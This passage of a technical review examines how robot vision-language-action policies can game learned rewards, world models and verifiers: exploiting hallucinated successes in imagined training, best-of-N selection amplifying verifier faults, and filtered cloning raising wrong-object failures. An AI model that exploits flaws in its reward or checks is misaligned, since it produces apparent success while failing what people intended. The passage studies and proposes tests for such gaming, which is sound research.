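Across six other physical tasks, the full WoVR+ method raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8%. WoVR itself raised it from 51.1% to 80.0% on one robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one.

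### Updating the model along with the policy

A world model trained on the cloned policy's attempts may predict badly once fine-tuning has changed the policy. Jiang and colleagues therefore pause fine-tuning partway through, run the improved policy in the real environment and train the model further on the resulting data. This is similar to DAgger, which also collects new training data by running the updated policy.

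The comparison controls for the amount of data. The final success rate on the two LIBERO suites was 77.5% with 2,500 attempts by the cloned policy, and 82.5% with 1,500 attempts by the cloned policy and 1,000 by the improved one. Increasing the cloned policy's attempts from 1,500 to 2,500 added only 1.7 points, so which policy produced the data mattered more than how much there was.

They also tracked success in the world model and in LIBERO during training. Before the update, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update, the two matched more closely.

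Liu and colleagues repeat the same cycle on a physical robot. After one round of training, success rates on their two tasks had risen by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points. After they updated the model and trained again, the total gains were 36.7 and 26.6 points.

### Paying less for doubtful predictions

Chen and colleagues keep the world model fixed and add a network that estimates how far each generated clip departs from reality. They train this detector by comparing generated clips with the recordings of the same actions, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. If $H$ is the detector's score, from 0 to 1, and $R$ the original reward, the policy receives

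$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)R.$$

The detector agreed well with people's judgements of 50 clips (AUROC 0.94). Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, so a sharp picture doesn't mean the prediction is correct.

| LIBERO suite | Cloned policy | Imagined training, no detector | With detector ($\alpha=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
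| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

With $\alpha=0.3$, the detector slightly reduced success on the Goal suite, possibly because the penalty was too weak. Success there reached 66.2% with $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.3$, even a success with the highest possible hallucination score earns a reward of 0.7, while a failure earns 0. A policy that could produce only failures and hallucinated successes would therefore still learn to produce hallucinated successes.

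On a physical G1 robot, the cloned policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, the policy trained with WoVR in 29, and the one trained with the detector in 32. A difference of three trials could easily be due to chance.

### Measured and assumed exploitation

These papers all describe hallucination as a danger to training, but they provide different amounts of evidence that policies exploit it.

| Work | What it measured | Does this show exploitation? |
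|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Imagined and simulator success during training | Partly: a gap grew during optimisation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Overestimated success when replaying recorded actions | No: it shows errors in the model |
| Chen and colleagues | Detector accuracy, and success with and without it | No: they assume exploitation |
| Liu and colleagues | Predicted outcomes of test recordings | No: it shows errors in the model |

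Jiang and colleagues come closest to showing exploitation, but their real success rate only lags behind the imagined one. By the formal definition, exploitation requires real success to fall between two versions of the policy while imagined success rises. If imagined success rises from 60% to 90% while real success rises from 60% to 70%, the model is too optimistic but still ranks the later policy correctly.

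Chen and colleagues' results contain a possible case. On the Object suite without the detector, success in LIBERO fell from 54.2% after 120 training steps to 49.6% after 200, whereas with the detector it hardly changed. But they don't report imagined success at those two points, and the fall could be noise.

Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence against severe exploitation. They ran two policies on each of three physical tasks, and the success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with those in the world model. That is impressive, but some of the correlation may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others. Exploitation concerns how two policies rank on the same task, and this experiment contains just three such comparisons.

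VLA-RFT (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports good results from fine-tuning in a learned world model, using a reward that measures visual similarity. A rise in real success in either VLA-RFT or World-VLA-Loop shows that the training helped overall, but exploitation might still have reduced the gain.

The practical damage so far seems limited. In most of these experiments, imagined training improved the policy even without the proposed remedy. With the same 2,500 LIBERO attempts per suite, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%, while GRPO directly in the simulator reached 44.6%. When data are scarce, training in an imperfect model can therefore work better than direct trial and error. Direct training did better when data were plentiful. On two RoboTwin tasks with random starting positions, Zhou and colleagues' method reached 91.8% and 93.8%, compared with 94.5% and 98.8% for reinforcement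 learning that ran to convergence in the simulator.

A more direct test would take little effort in LIBERO. A developer could save the policy at several points during imagined training, run each version in both the world model and the simulator from the same starting positions, and look for pairs of versions that the world model and the simulator rank in opposite orders. The developer could also take the action sequences that succeeded in imagination and replay them in the simulator. If the policy is learning to exploit the world model, the share of these sequences that fail should grow as training continues.

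Fine-tuning in a world model can thus produce gaming even when the reward is correct. Suppose a developer trains the drawer policy in a learned model and keeps the rule that the middle drawer must open by 54 mm. If the model wrongly predicts that brushing the handle will open the drawer, the rule correctly gives the imagined attempt a reward of 1. Training then makes the policy brush the handle more often, although the real drawer stays shut.

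## Choosing among sampled actions with a value function or verifier

A developer can also use a score without retraining the cloned network. The network generates several actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N selection. It is a kind of test-time scaling because it uses extra computation while the robot is running instead of during training.

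Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, set out the procedure, which the robot repeats at every decision:

1. The frozen policy receives the current images and the instruction, and produces $N$ candidate action chunks. A flow-matching policy such as $\pi_0$ does this by starting from $N$ different samples of noise.
2. A verifier gives each candidate a score $f(s_t, a_t^{(i)})$, where $s_t$ includes the images and the instruction.
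3. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score, $a_t^\star = \arg\max_i f(s_t, a_t^{(i)})$.
4. The cameras take new images, and the procedure starts again.

If each sampled chunk has a one-in-eight chance of catching the drawer handle, there is a 66% chance that at least one of eight candidates would catch it. A perfect verifier would always pick a successful candidate when there was one, so the robot would catch the handle about five times as often without any change in the network's skill.

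### What the verifiers learn to score

V-GPS, an early example from 2024, scores candidates with a learned value function. According to Wan and colleagues, this function comes from offline reinforcement learning, which works from recorded attempts instead of new ones. Training of this kind typically moves the estimate for each recorded action towards

$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

the reward received plus the discounted value of the state that came next. Credit for an opened drawer therefore spreads backwards from the last step to the pull, the grasp and the approach. For an action that appears in no recording, the estimate is a guess, and nothing in the data corrects it.

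In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) instead trained their verifier on distance to demonstrated actions. For each recorded moment, they sampled several actions from a policy and compared them in pairs, preferring the action closer to the operator's. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters learned from 20 million of these comparisons to score the preferred actions higher. This training did not use task outcomes. But at deployment the verifier scores the robot's own candidate actions, which makes likeness to a demonstrator a score that selection can exploit, unlike the ordinary cloning loss.

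Pairing the verifier with OpenVLA raised average success on four tasks in the SIMPLER simulator to 47.5%, 9 percentage points above OpenVLA alone. On a physical arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the gain was 25 points. Each method had only 40 physical trials, so the margin of error is about 20 points. In the same simulated tests, OpenVLA did worse with V-GPS's value function than without it.

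*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects among instructions as well as actions. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model writes several rewordings of the user's request. At each decision, the policy samples action chunks for every rewording, and a verifier called CoVer picks the best rewording and the best chunk. CoVer learned from successful demonstrations to match each scene and instruction with its accompanying action, using actions from other examples as mismatches. Compared with training the policy further on the same data, this method raised success on SIMPLER by 22 points on familiar tasks and 13 on unfamiliar ones. The reported gain on physical robots was 45 points.

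Other groups have changed what the verifier's score measures. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) gives the verifier depth measurements and trains it to reason about contact, clearance and progress. It reports a gain of 18.0 points over OpenVLA on SIMPLER. *TapSampling* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) trains its verifier to predict progress. In a demonstration of $t$ steps, a chunk of $k$ steps counts as progress of $k/t$, and the same movements played backwards count as $-k/t$. On CALVIN, which chains five tasks, this raised the average number of tasks OpenVLA completed from 3.30 to 3.51.

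The progress target is a reasonable score, but it can differ from the goal. A chunk from a quick demonstration has a higher target than one from a slow demonstration, so the verifier may favour hurried movements. The verifier's negative examples are all reversed movements, so none shows a robot competently approaching the wrong object.

### How far selection can move a policy

Best-of-N selection changes what the robot does in a given situation, so it changes the robot's policy even though the weights stay frozen. In a *RoboMonkey* experiment, Kwok and colleagues drew actions uniformly at random and had a perfect judge pick the one closest to the operator's. With more than 100 candidates, selection alone produced a more accurate action than OpenVLA's own.

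When the candidates do come from the policy, we can calculate how far selection moves its behaviour. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's possible actions that score below a given action. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ samples has a rank below $x$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $x^N$. Selection therefore makes an action of rank $u$ more or less likely by a factor of $N u^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

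$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is about 1.2 nats for $N=8$ and 2.5 for $N=32$ (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). The divergence is smaller if some candidates tie, so the formula gives an upper limit, which depends only on $N$ and holds however bad the verifier is.

The same factor shows that no action can become more than $N$ times as likely. Suppose the policy proposes a certain bad action 1% of the time, perhaps a reach for the wrong drawer, and the verifier always ranks it first. The robot then executes it whenever it appears among the candidates, with probability

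$$1-(1-0.01)^N,$$

or about 8% of decisions with 8 candidates and 28% with 32. If the policy never proposes the bad action, the verifier can't select it.

Even with a cap of 1.2 nats, a developer who relied on the policy resembling its demonstrators loses most of that guarantee. With eight candidates, the policy takes an action that scores in roughly the top quarter in 91% of decisions, up from 26% without selection. The total variation distance is 0.65, so selection at a single decision can make an outcome up to 65 percentage points more likely.

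The cap also applies to each decision separately. A robot that executes 8 steps at a time makes 25 decisions in a 200-step attempt. If the policy has a 1% chance of sampling the bad action at each decision, and one bad action is enough to spoil the attempt, the policy alone spoils 22% of attempts. Best-of-8 selection with the faulty verifier raises that to 87%. Selection can also lead the robot through a series of individually plausible chunks into a state that no operator visited, where the policy's proposals may be poor.

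Training isn't limited in this way, because each update changes the weights. The network can start to produce movements it never produced before, and the next update can build on them. Reinforcement learning might therefore teach an arm to flip a brick even if it never did so before, which best-of-N selection can't do. Even retraining on selected rollouts removes the limit, because the rollouts chosen in one round affect which candidates the policy generates in the next.

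Keeping the network frozen doesn't prevent gaming, though, as the rise in wrong stacks under Luo and colleagues' noise selector showed.

### Candidates that the policy didn't propose

Several of these systems don't sample candidates directly from the policy under the user's instruction, so the cap doesn't apply to them in its simple form. RoboMonkey takes a few samples from the policy, fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to their movements and draws its candidates from the Gaussian, because sampling from it is faster than querying the policy many times. The factor of $N$ then limits the change from the Gaussian instead of from the policy.

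This matters when there are two good ways to move. If two samples pass to the left of a cup and two to the right, the centre of the Gaussian runs through the cup. The training comparisons may not teach the verifier to reject this middle path. When it is compared with the left path, the left path wins if the operator went left, and the middle path wins if the operator went right. If operators choose each side equally often, the two paths win equally often.

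TapSampling discards candidates that score below a threshold and executes a weighted average of the others. It therefore isn't strictly best-of-N, and it too can produce a movement that the policy never proposed. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a single stable action, which seems right when the candidates are small variations on one movement.

The policy generates all of CoVer's candidate actions, but from different rewordings of the instruction. Suppose one rewording of "open the middle drawer" leaves out the word "middle". The policy may then propose pulling the upper drawer. CoVer might rate this pull highly, because it scores an action chunk against the rewording it has chosen rather than the original request. Selection would favour such a rewording if its actions were easier to match. Checking every rewording before the robot starts would take little extra work, since the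 system prepares them in advance.

### What happens as the number of candidates grows

If a verifier has faults that selection can exploit, sampling more candidates should eventually make the robot worse. Park and colleagues tested up to 32 candidates. Their verifier, DiVeR, is a small network trained on the policy's attempts to tell actions in successful attempts from actions in failed ones. It gives more weight to moments when the policy's candidates differ widely, such as just before a grasp, because that is when the choice matters. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long. The last column shows KDPE, which is not trained on outcomes and picks the candidate in the densest cluster.

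| Candidates | $\pi_0$ with DiVeR | $\pi_{0.5}$ with DiVeR | $\pi_0$ with KDPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 93.5% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 96.0% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 87.5% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| 32 | 89.3% | 97.5% | 82.3% |

With DiVeR, success rose at every step. With KDPE, it rose a little and then fell below its initial level, as we would expect if selection were exploiting a poor score. But the test used 20 starting positions for each of ten tasks, so a fall of two points could easily be due to chance.

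In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) also tried up to 32 candidates, sampling actions from $\pi_{0.5}$ and choosing among them with a value function, on simulated tasks of picking up household objects. Average success was highest with 32 candidates, though only marginally higher than with 8 or 16, and choosing an action from 32 took 3.49 times as long as with a single sample.

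These results count against the idea that selection soon leads to serious gaming. In both studies, however, the score came from measured outcomes of the same policy's attempts, which is close to the best case. Korniak and colleagues also retrained their value function over ten rounds of new attempts and scored each candidate by the lowest of several estimates, which makes a single overestimate less harmful. Neither result is much evidence about a general-purpose verifier trained without any of the policy's attempts.

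Park and colleagues tried one such verifier, Robometer, the reward model Luo and colleagues used to train the policies that learned to open the wrong drawer. They simulated each of 16 candidate actions and scored the resulting images with Robometer. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 43.1% to 50.1%, while DiVeR reached 54.7%. The success rate alone doesn't show whether wrong-object failures also rose, as they did in the drawer experiment.

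### Selection and training with the same kind of critic

Korniak and colleagues compared selection with OGPO, a method that trains the policy to produce actions a learned value function rates highly. OGPO did considerably better on the training tasks and on the same objects in new scenes, but much worse on some unfamiliar objects. After training on 144 tasks, none of which involved a wine bottle, the OGPO policy picked up wine bottles in about 12% of attempts, well below the original policy's rate. Best-of-32 selection with the frozen policy succeeded in about 44%.

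This fits the fact that selection limits how far the policy's behaviour can change, while training does not. Training can improve the policy beyond anything selection could find, but it can also destroy skills that selection leaves intact. The failed grasps aren't evidence of gaming, because the policy may simply have forgotten how to hold a bottle. To show gaming, one would need to find that the value function gave those grasps high scores.

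### Choosing at random as a control

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* that picking at random among independent samples from the policy gives exactly the same distribution of actions as sampling once. Under best-of-N, any real difference between random choice and the verifier's choice must therefore come from the verifier's ranking rather than from sampling several actions.

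| Study and policy | One sample | Random choice | Learned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, $\pi_0$, 16 candidates | 32.2% | 33.0% | 38.1% |
| Park and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$, 16 candidates | 43.1% | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| Hsieh and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$, 2 candidates | 78.8% | 77.5% | 82.3% |

Choosing at random among the sampled actions made almost no difference in either study, as expected. In Hsieh and colleagues' simulated tasks, the gain from choosing with a value function or verifier is small enough to be uncertain even with 600 attempts per method. On physical robots, Hsieh and colleagues report a rise from 44.7% to 67.3%, and Park and colleagues report a rise from 58.3% to 71.9%. Park and colleagues made 96 attempts per method, so the true gain in their study could be anywhere from almost nothing to 27 points.

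The control also helps to interpret failures. A verifier whose scores were pure noise would choose at random and leave the success rate unchanged. TACO, which selects the actions most familiar to the policy, came close to this in Park and colleagues' kitchen tests, with success rates of 32.7% for $\pi_0$ and 43.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$. If a policy does clearly worse with a verifier than with random choice, the verifier must be systematically selecting bad actions.

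V-GPS's poor result with OpenVLA is harder to interpret. OpenVLA normally takes its most probable action, but V-GPS needs varied samples to choose from, and these may be worse on average. Choosing randomly from the same samples would show how much of the drop came from sampling and how much from the value function's ranking.

### Selecting with a score and searching against it

Wan and colleagues distinguish between using a verifier's scores to select among candidates and searching for behaviour that scores well. When a developer filters demonstrations or ranks policies, the candidates were produced without using the score, so errors tend to average out and the verifier mainly needs to be accurate on average. When a policy is trained on the score, training favours whatever behaviour scores well, so one rare region of wrong scores can make the verifier unusable. Their survey classes ranking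 one action above another as selection.

Best-of-N fits that group in that the policy samples candidates without seeing any scores. But scoring errors don't average out, because the robot executes only the top-scoring candidate. The verifier in the earlier example could be right about 99% of the policy's proposals and still send the robot to the wrong drawer in 28% of decisions. With two or four candidates, average accuracy may be a good enough guide. As $N$ grows, the verifier's accuracy on the actions it scores highest matters more.

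Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a simpler case, in which the verifier only passes or fails each candidate. Their experiments are on language models, but the mathematics applies to any sampler. Let $s$ be the share of good candidates, TPR the fraction of good ones that pass and FPR the fraction of bad ones that pass. If the system keeps sampling until a candidate passes, that candidate is good with probability

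$$\frac{s\cdot\text{TPR}}{s\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-s)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

If 17% of a policy's chunks are good, and the verifier passes 90% of good chunks and 10% of bad ones, then 65% of the chunks that pass are good. More sampling can't raise this share, so performance levels off. A verifier with graded scores can do better if its highest scores are its most reliable, but if its highest scores are mistakes, performance falls as the number of samples $N$ grows.

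### Unfamiliar actions, gaming and held-out verifiers

A verifier may rank actions badly simply because its training data contained none like them. RoboMonkey's verifier was trained on actions from one reference policy. Another VLA may move at a different speed or approach objects differently, and the verifier's scores for its actions may then be poorly related to their quality. DiVeR and the verifier from Hsieh and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they are trained on attempts by the same policy whose actions they later score.

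Poor ranking of this kind is gaming in the narrow sense only if selection makes a particular failure more common because the verifier scores it highly. A developer can look for this by recording the candidates at each decision and checking which failures become more frequent as $N$ increases. If the verifier is uninformative, the mix of failures should stay about the same as under random choice.

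The selected action's score is a poor guide to which of these is happening, because it rises with $N$ even when nothing is wrong. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the verifier's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 8 scores will be about 0.14 above average, and the highest of 32 about 0.21 above, but the robot will behave equally well in both cases.

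Held-out verifiers can help here. Wan and colleagues propose them for checking trained policies, and a developer can treat a larger $N$ as the equivalent of more training. One verifier selects the action, and others that played no part in the choice rescore it. The developer also measures real success on a sample of attempts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidates | Selecting verifier | Held-out verifiers | Real success |
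|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 32 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 45% |

At 8 candidates, the held-out verifiers' scores rise by 0.10, which is 56% of the selecting verifier's 0.18 gain. Some shortfall is normal because part of any selected score is luck. Between 8 and 32 candidates, the selecting verifier's score keeps rising while the held-out scores and the success rate fall. Luck alone would leave the held-out scores level, so the fall suggests that the selecting verifier gives its highest scores to worse actions. The developer should examine those actions and use at most 8 candidates until the verifier is fixed.

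Shared faults remain a problem here because many verifiers are trained on similar collections of successful demonstrations. A developer can test for one likely fault by changing the instruction from the middle drawer to the upper one and rescoring the same recorded candidates, whose ranking should change. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier would fail this test by design, because they train a separate one for each task and don't give it the instruction as input. That is harmless while the robot does only that task, but in a robot that takes new instructions, the same verifier would keep choosing actions that suited the old instruction.

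## Imitation of selected or reward-weighted data

Attempts that a verifier selects while the robot runs can also become training data. A developer who clones the best of them uses the ordinary cloning loss, but the policy is copying attempts chosen for their scores.

### Weights in the cloning loss

Korniak and colleagues write this kind of training as cloning with a weight $w$ on each example:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a,\ell)\sim\mathcal D}\big[w(o,a,\ell)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)\big].$$

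If every weight is 1, this is plain behaviour cloning. In filtered cloning, the weight is 1 for examples from attempts that pass a test, such as a success check, and 0 for all others. In reward-weighted regression, the weight rises smoothly with the reward. A common choice is $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. Ideally, this produces the exponential tilt described earlier.

Advantage conditioning keeps all the examples, but adds an input that tells the policy during training whether each action was good. In use, the developer always sets this input to "good". By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned the labelled data perfectly then acts according to

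$$\pi(a\mid o,\text{good}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid o,a)}{P(\text{good}\mid o)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is what plain cloning of the same data would produce. This is also the policy that results from cloning only the actions with a "good" label. The practical difference is that the network learns from the other actions too. Amin and colleagues prefer conditioning for this reason, and describe weighted regression as in effect a kind of filtered imitation, because it discards or plays down much of the data.

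### Success filtering as a reward step

Suppose the policy collects its own attempts and a filter gives each attempt $\tau$ a weight $w(\tau)$ of 1 or 0. The policy's acceptance rate is $J_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[w(\tau)]$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_w = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[w(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning with $w$ as its reward would follow this gradient. At the start of fine-tuning, cloning the accepted attempts follows the same gradient, up to a constant factor. Rejected attempts add nothing to the sum, but they become rarer because the probabilities must add up to 1. The two methods differ after the first update because cloning keeps using the old attempts, while reinforcement learning collects new ones.

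The filter's errors therefore act like errors in a reward. In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 40% of attempts, performs the task on the wrong object in 10% and fails in some other way in 50%. The calculation assumes that the clone reproduces the mix of attempts it was trained on.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Filter accepts | Accepted, out of all attempts | Share of retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
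| Success | 40% | 90% | 36% | 81% |
| Wrong object | 10% | 60% | 6% | 13% |
| Other failure | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 6% |

Success doubles, but wrong-object failures also rise, from 10% to 13%, because the filter accepts 60% of them compared with 44.5% of attempts overall. As in the drawer experiment, a failure becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt.

A developer could easily miss that the filter accepts most of the wrong-object failures, because its overall figures look respectable. It classifies 87.5% of attempts correctly and accepts only 14% of all failures.

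### Repeating the cycle

Developers often run the new policy, filter its attempts and train again by imitating the ones that pass. The effect on wrong-object failures depends on why the filter makes mistakes.

If the filter's mistakes are random, so that any wrong-object attempt has a 60% chance of passing, then after $n$ rounds an outcome's share is proportional to $p_0 a^n$, where $p_0$ is its original share and $a$ is its acceptance rate. KL-penalised optimisation gives the same distribution when the reward is $\log a$ and the penalty weight is $\beta = 1/n$, so adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The share of wrong-object failures rises at first, then falls because successes pass more often.

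But a filter that is a fixed neural network will tend to repeat its mistakes on similar attempts. Suppose it always accepts six in ten of the wrong-object attempts, perhaps those in which the gripper hides the object's colour, and always rejects the rest. After one round, only the kind it accepts is left, so the filter accepts everything the new policy does and further rounds change nothing.

| After round | Success and wrong object, random mistakes | Success and wrong object, consistent mistakes |
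|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% and 10% | 40% and 10% |
| 1 | 81% and 13% | 81% and 13% |
| 2 | 90% and 10% | 81% and 13% |
| 3 | 93% and 7% | 81% and 13% |

If the filter's mistakes were consistent, it would report a 100% success rate for a policy that takes the wrong object in 13% of attempts. Real filters probably fall between the two columns. The table also leaves out some of the ways the policy changes between rounds. A network trained on selected attempts can produce variations on them, and the next round selects among those variations.

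### Asking for good actions in RECAP

The best-known system of this kind is RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. Amin and colleagues describe its cycle in the 2026 conference version of their paper. The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a value function learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt.

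RECAP then uses the value function to label individual actions. Suppose it predicts that 400 steps remain before the robot executes a one-second chunk of 50 steps, and that 300 remain afterwards. The advantage is $-50-300+400=50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If a fumbled grasp had raised the estimate to 420, the advantage would be −70. The policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When an operator takes over to correct the robot, RECAP labels the operator's actions positive whatever the value function predicts.

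Each round retrains the value function and the policy from their pretrained weights, using all the data collected so far for the task. Amin and colleagues found that restarting from these weights helped avoid drift. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding data from the robot's own deployment more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised completions per hour by 50%. Advantage-weighted regression on the same data reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy.

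One experiment shows how much the learned behaviour depends on the test for success. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Had the test also accepted folds with the collar facing down, training would have changed the policy little.

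People judged success in RECAP, which is about as close to the designers' intentions as a score can get, but the paper's main text doesn't report how often they accepted bad attempts. If the people who measured the final success rate used the same criteria as those who labelled the training attempts, a gap in those criteria would have raised both the training reward and the final success rate. The time penalty also adds some pressure to rush, because a hasty fold earns more reward than a careful one when both pass.

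None of this is visible in the robot's behaviour once training is over. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, the value function only supplies training labels and never runs on the deployed robot. Someone who inspected that robot would find a policy trained to predict actions, with one extra input permanently set to "True".

### Cloning verified attempts

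In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), VERITAS clones attempts steered by a verifier. A vision-language model uses the first image to mark a path of points for the gripper to follow, and best-of-N selection picks the action chunks that stay closest to this path. Zhang and Shah keep the successful attempts and fine-tune the original policy on them with the ordinary cloning loss.

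In simulation, steering alone raised average success on four tasks by 12.6 percentage points. Cloning 656 successful attempts raised it by 9.7 points without any steering, so cloning gave the policy most of the benefit of steering. Most of the cloning gain came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks improved by less than 4 points on average.

Zhang and Shah compared these attempts with human demonstrations on physical robots, using 20 to 100 of each, and found them about equally useful for training. With 50 examples of picking up a computer mouse, a policy trained on the robot's own attempts succeeded 65% of the time, and one trained on human demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference is one trial, and the experiment was too small to detect a moderate advantage for either source.

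If the vision-language model draws a path to the wrong drawer, the robot may well open that drawer, but the attempt enters the training data only if someone or something then judges it a success. The verifier's errors therefore matter less here than that final judgement. Zhang and Shah don't say who or what made the judgement, and they report no rate of false acceptances.

### The same attempts under two scores

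Wu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the score matters even when a policy is trained purely by cloning. Besides the PPO experiments described earlier, they collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks on physical robots. A model scored the progress visible in up to ten frames of each attempt, and the attempt's score was the mean of its three highest values. Wu and colleagues then duplicated the best attempts, cut good ones off shortly after progress peaked, and discarded the worst.

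They did this once with a general vision-language model and once with their own progress model, using the same attempts and prompts. The table shows success in 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Data chosen by the general model | Data chosen by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
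| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

On the drawer task, the two fine-tuned policies differ by 43 points. They had the same starting policy, attempts and loss, so most of this difference must come from the choice of data. The progress model's smaller gains of 12 to 15 points with the can and the drawer could be due to chance.

The fall from 46.7% to 18.3% shows that a bad score can do harm through cloning, but it doesn't establish gaming. The general model may simply have discarded the most useful attempts, and Wu and colleagues don't break the failures down by type.

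The progress model's accuracy was tested on held-out recordings, but not on the physical attempts it selected. On those recordings, its estimate was within 0.2 of the right value, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 51% of cases. Its training labels came from frame order in successful or demonstration videos, with later frames counting as further progress, so they didn't teach the model to give a lower score to a competent execution on the wrong object. Using the highest scores and cutting attempts off after their peak also favours moments that look good. If a robot puts the can on the cube and then knocks it off while withdrawing its arm, the attempt could still supply a training example that ends just before the can falls.

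### Filtering across many tasks

Korniak and colleagues ask whether filtered cloning improves a general-purpose policy on tasks outside its training. In each round, a frozen policy attempts a set of simulated tasks, and the filter keeps the successful attempts for cloning. They compare this with best-of-N selection and OGPO, which both use a learned value function.

All three methods generalised somewhat to new tasks when the training tasks were diverse enough, but filtered cloning did so substantially less than the other two. This supports using value functions to improve robots but provides little evidence about gaming. The study formally defines each task by its reward, so any attempt that earns the reward counts as a success. A false acceptance could arise only if the reward differed from what people wanted.

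The prediction that cloning filtered attempts makes wrong-object failures more common rests on the arithmetic and on what Luo and colleagues found with PPO and noise selection, but none of these results directly confirms it. A developer could test it with little effort by having a person watch 100 accepted attempts and sort them by outcome, then do the same with 100 attempts by the new policy.

### What "trained by imitation" leaves out

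"Trained by imitation" describes a loss function, and it applies to every policy in this section except those trained with OGPO or chosen by best-of-N selection, since each learned to predict recorded actions. But the argument that cloning can't game a score assumes there is no search for high scores, and training these policies involved such a search. The policy produced varied attempts, some were selected using a score, and training made those more frequent. If a fault in the score made a failure more common, that is gaming in the narrow sense.

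Knowing whether outcome scores shaped the training data is more useful for judging the risk of gaming than knowing that a policy was trained by imitation. A purely cloned policy avoids this risk under the conditions given earlier, but a policy cloned from its own accepted attempts does not. The developer of such a policy should be able to say what accepted the attempts, how often it accepts each kind of failure, and how many rounds of selection and training there were.

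Defenders of imitation can reply that filtering is much milder than free exploration, because a filter can only keep or drop what the policy has already done. Zhang and Shah similarly argue that self-generated data stay close to the policy's existing behaviour. In the worked example, the filter keeps 44.5% of attempts, so one round can make a behaviour at most $1/0.445$, or about 2.2, times as frequent in the training data. Wrong-object failures could not have risen above about 22%, even if the filter had kept all of them. Reinforcement learning has no such limit over thousands of updates.

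This seems right for a single round with a lenient filter. A strict filter that keeps 5% of attempts can make a behaviour up to twenty times as common, and these limits multiply over successive rounds. The data also stay close to the policy's own behaviour, which differs from the demonstrations. A cloned policy makes mistakes that no operator made, and if the filter accepts one, training copies it as faithfully as it would a demonstration.

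The reply is strongest when the score selects only among human demonstrations. A bad filter could favour operators who tug the drawer and let go, but it could not add behaviour that no operator demonstrated.
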